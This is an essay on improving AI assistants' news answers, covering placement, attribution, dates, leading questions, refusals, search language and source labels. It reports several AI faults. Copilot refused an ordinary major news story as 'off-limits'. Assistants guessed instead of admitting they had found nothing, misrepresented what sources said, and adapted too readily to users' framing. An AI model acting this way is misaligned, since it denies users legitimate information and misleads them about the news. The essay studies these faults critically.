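Google could put its summary below the first few results, or behind a button. Readers would see the reporting first, and publishers might keep more visits. In the experiment that removed AI Overviews, only the overviews at the top of the page measurably reduced clicks. But Google had chosen the positions, so something other than position may explain the difference.

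Readers who want the summary would have to scroll or press a button. That seems a small inconvenience, since people who saw no summaries were just as satisfied. Google would take the larger risk, because impatient users might go to ChatGPT. Google could resolve much of this uncertainty by randomly varying where the summary appears for a sample of users.

An AI assistant has to display its answer prominently, because that is what the user came for, but it could put the headlines of two or three news reports above the answer.

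### Disagreement and attribution

Copilot used a Czech Radio article about a debate between two people with opposing views, but reported only one of those views. Giving both sides equal space is not always the remedy. Yezza and colleagues also fault answers that wrongly imply two views have equal support. An assistant therefore has to judge how well supported each view is, which is harder than quoting both.

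Disagreements about numbers are easier to preserve. GPT-5 could have given its Hindi-speaking user the differing figures from the BBC and a shipping site for the Indian share of the world's seafarers. The answer would have been a sentence longer, and a user who wanted one number would have had to choose between them.

Attribution matters most when one side of a dispute supplies the explanation. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot answered that the United States was "imposing tariffs equivalent to those applied by its trading partners", taking account of subsidies, taxes and restrictive regulations. Radio-Canada's journalist objected that this was the White House's claim, which several economists had refuted. A better answer could read:

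> The White House says the tariffs it announced on 2 April 2025 reflect the barriers other countries put up against American goods, including taxes, subsidies and regulations. The formula the US Trade Representative published divides the US trade deficit in goods with a country by US imports from that country, and does not measure those barriers directly. The White House then halved the result and set a minimum of 10%. Several economists reject the claim that these rates match what other countries charge.

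Both versions report the White House's explanation, but only the second attributes it and includes the calculation the user asked about. Each part of the second version can also have its own link, to the White House, the formula or the economists. It takes longer to read, and it would need another sentence about later changes to the rates.

### Dates

When the BBC asked Copilot whether people should worry about bird flu, it said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC page from 2006. It also told CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, citing a CBC article from 2023. Sweden joined in 2024, which brought the total to 32.

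Both statements probably matched the pages that Copilot cited, so an automatic check of claims against sources would have passed them. A date in the sentence would have exposed the problem, because a reader told that "in 2006, researchers in Oxford were testing a vaccine" can see the news is old.

Adding dates is probably the easiest of these changes. Dates take only a few words, and the day of publication is usually enough, whereas working out who reported a fact first may require the hour. On a developing story, the assistant could also give the time of the latest report and say which details officials had not confirmed. Death tolls are a good example, since the Myanmar earthquake was among the subjects that assistants handled worst. But a date doesn't correct an outdated fact, and a reader in a hurry may miss it.

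### Questions that lean one way

Broadcasters in two countries asked AI assistants whether Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada was yes, mainly against Canada and Mexico. Perplexity's answer to VRT in Belgium was yes, mainly against the European Union. An assistant can reasonably give Canadians more detail about Canada, but the two answers can't both be right about the main target.

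Yezza and colleagues suggest that assistants adapt too readily to a question's wording and to what it reveals about the user. They add that the audit did not focus on leading questions, so its examples are only suggestive. The request to use a particular broadcaster's reports probably also contributed, since Canadian reporting concentrates on Canada.

The stronger evidence is that assistants in the Stanford test often left false statements in questions uncorrected. An assistant could check a question's assumptions before searching for the answer and put any correction in its first sentence. This requires an extra search and risks "correcting" a user who is right, as Gemini did when it denied that two astronauts had been stuck in space. Corrections therefore need sources as much as other claims do.

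### Declining to answer

An assistant should admit when it has found nothing. When Georgia's public broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found no report on the broadcaster's site, 1tv.ge. Instead of saying so, it concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, he had not.

An assistant can also be wrong to refuse a question. Copilot told NRK that the Frosta case, in which a small-town doctor was accused of abusing patients, was "off-limits", although it was one of the biggest stories in Norway. A good assistant would decline for lack of evidence, not because the subject was sensitive.

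The AI testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities, but it is not a news test. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025, *AA-Omniscience*) designed it to measure what a model can recall without outside help, and the current version allows no tools, including web search (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

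Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined or got partly right (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In November it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

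The table shows that a low rate doesn't by itself make a model more useful. Its figures are approximate results per 100 questions, calculated from the published scores, so the rows may not add up exactly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
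| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer, but it answers so many others correctly that it gives fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Carbon gives about seven fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.2, but also 21 fewer right ones. Carbon is the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be a reasonable view of news, since most readers don't check the answers and many people may receive the same error.

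Companies can reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an older version of the test, OpenAI cut the guessing rate from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. The rate then rose to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra, so the improvement doesn't always last. Scoring may be part of the reason, because accuracy on this test counts for twice as much as avoiding guesses in Artificial Analysis's overall index, which companies compete to lead.

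These rates can't predict how often an assistant with web search will be wrong about the news. They are most relevant when a search fails and the model must either answer from memory or report that it found nothing.

### Searching in the language of the event

All six assistants in the Stanford test did worst on Hindi news, for which they often relied on English pages. An assistant that searched in the language of the place where something happened, as well as in the user's language, might find the local report. It might also detect differences between the local and foreign accounts.

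Such sources are harder for foreign readers to check. Yezza and colleagues treat it as a fault when a source is in a different language from the answer, and give the example of Copilot supporting an English answer about Viktor Orbán with a German documentary. An assistant could avoid most of the difficulty by showing a translation of the sentence it relied on beside the link. The extra searching and translating would make answers slower and more expensive.

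Telling an assistant to search in Hindi might not be enough. The Stanford questions were already in Hindi, and the assistants still often missed the Hindi articles. If the search index contains few Hindi pages or ranks them poorly, the instruction will change little, and the company would have to improve the index.

### Labels on sources

When RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two pages from the Kremlin and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. Perplexity cited the Dutch satirical site De Speld on whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, without saying it was satire. It also described a cousin of the American vice president, JD Vance, as a "commentator" in an answer about why Ukraine's president does not wear suits. In each case, a short label such as "Russian government" or "satire" would have been enough. Assistants seldom add such labels, according to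 Novaknown's report on the audit of election answers.

Readers have been able to buy such labels since May 2026, when NewsGuard (2026) updated its browser extension to show its scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. When ChatGPT cited the Russian state agency TASS about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension displayed a score of 15 out of 100 and a warning to "proceed with maximum caution". OpenAI and Google did not build this feature. It costs $4.95 a month, and the people who pay for it are probably among the least likely to trust TASS even without it.

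A score is also less informative to a reader than a plain statement of who owns a site. A reader of the Kalamazoo Beacon most needs to know that all its stories are about one candidate. NewsGuard's extension links to a fuller description of each site, but the reader has to open it.

If OpenAI or Google built labels into their assistants, everyone would see them, but the companies would have to defend each one. A company that labelled the sites in the election audit would have labelled left-leaning ones about three times as often, because the chatbots cited them more, and would probably have been accused of bias. Labels stating who owns or funds a site are easier to defend than quality ratings, though even reporters could not find out who was behind some sites.

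A stricter choice is to leave out doubtful sources altogether. NewsGuard has launched a chatbot that draws only on the roughly 12,000 sites it rates as reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated. This should keep out most propaganda, but it would also exclude good local sites that NewsGuard has not yet rated. It could also make a government's own words harder to find. A reader may want to see what Iranian state media reported, as long as the answer identifies the source.

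### The companies' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for their models that resemble parts of the toolkit. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty, avoid flattering users and describe the significant views on a contested question fairly. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to offer balanced perspectives and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude.

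Such rules describe what a company is training its models to do, but the models don't always follow them. Despite OpenAI's rule on uncertainty, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer. Encouraging independent thinking is harder to measure, and it may conflict with the companies' interests, because a reader who leaves to read a newspaper article has stopped using the assistant.
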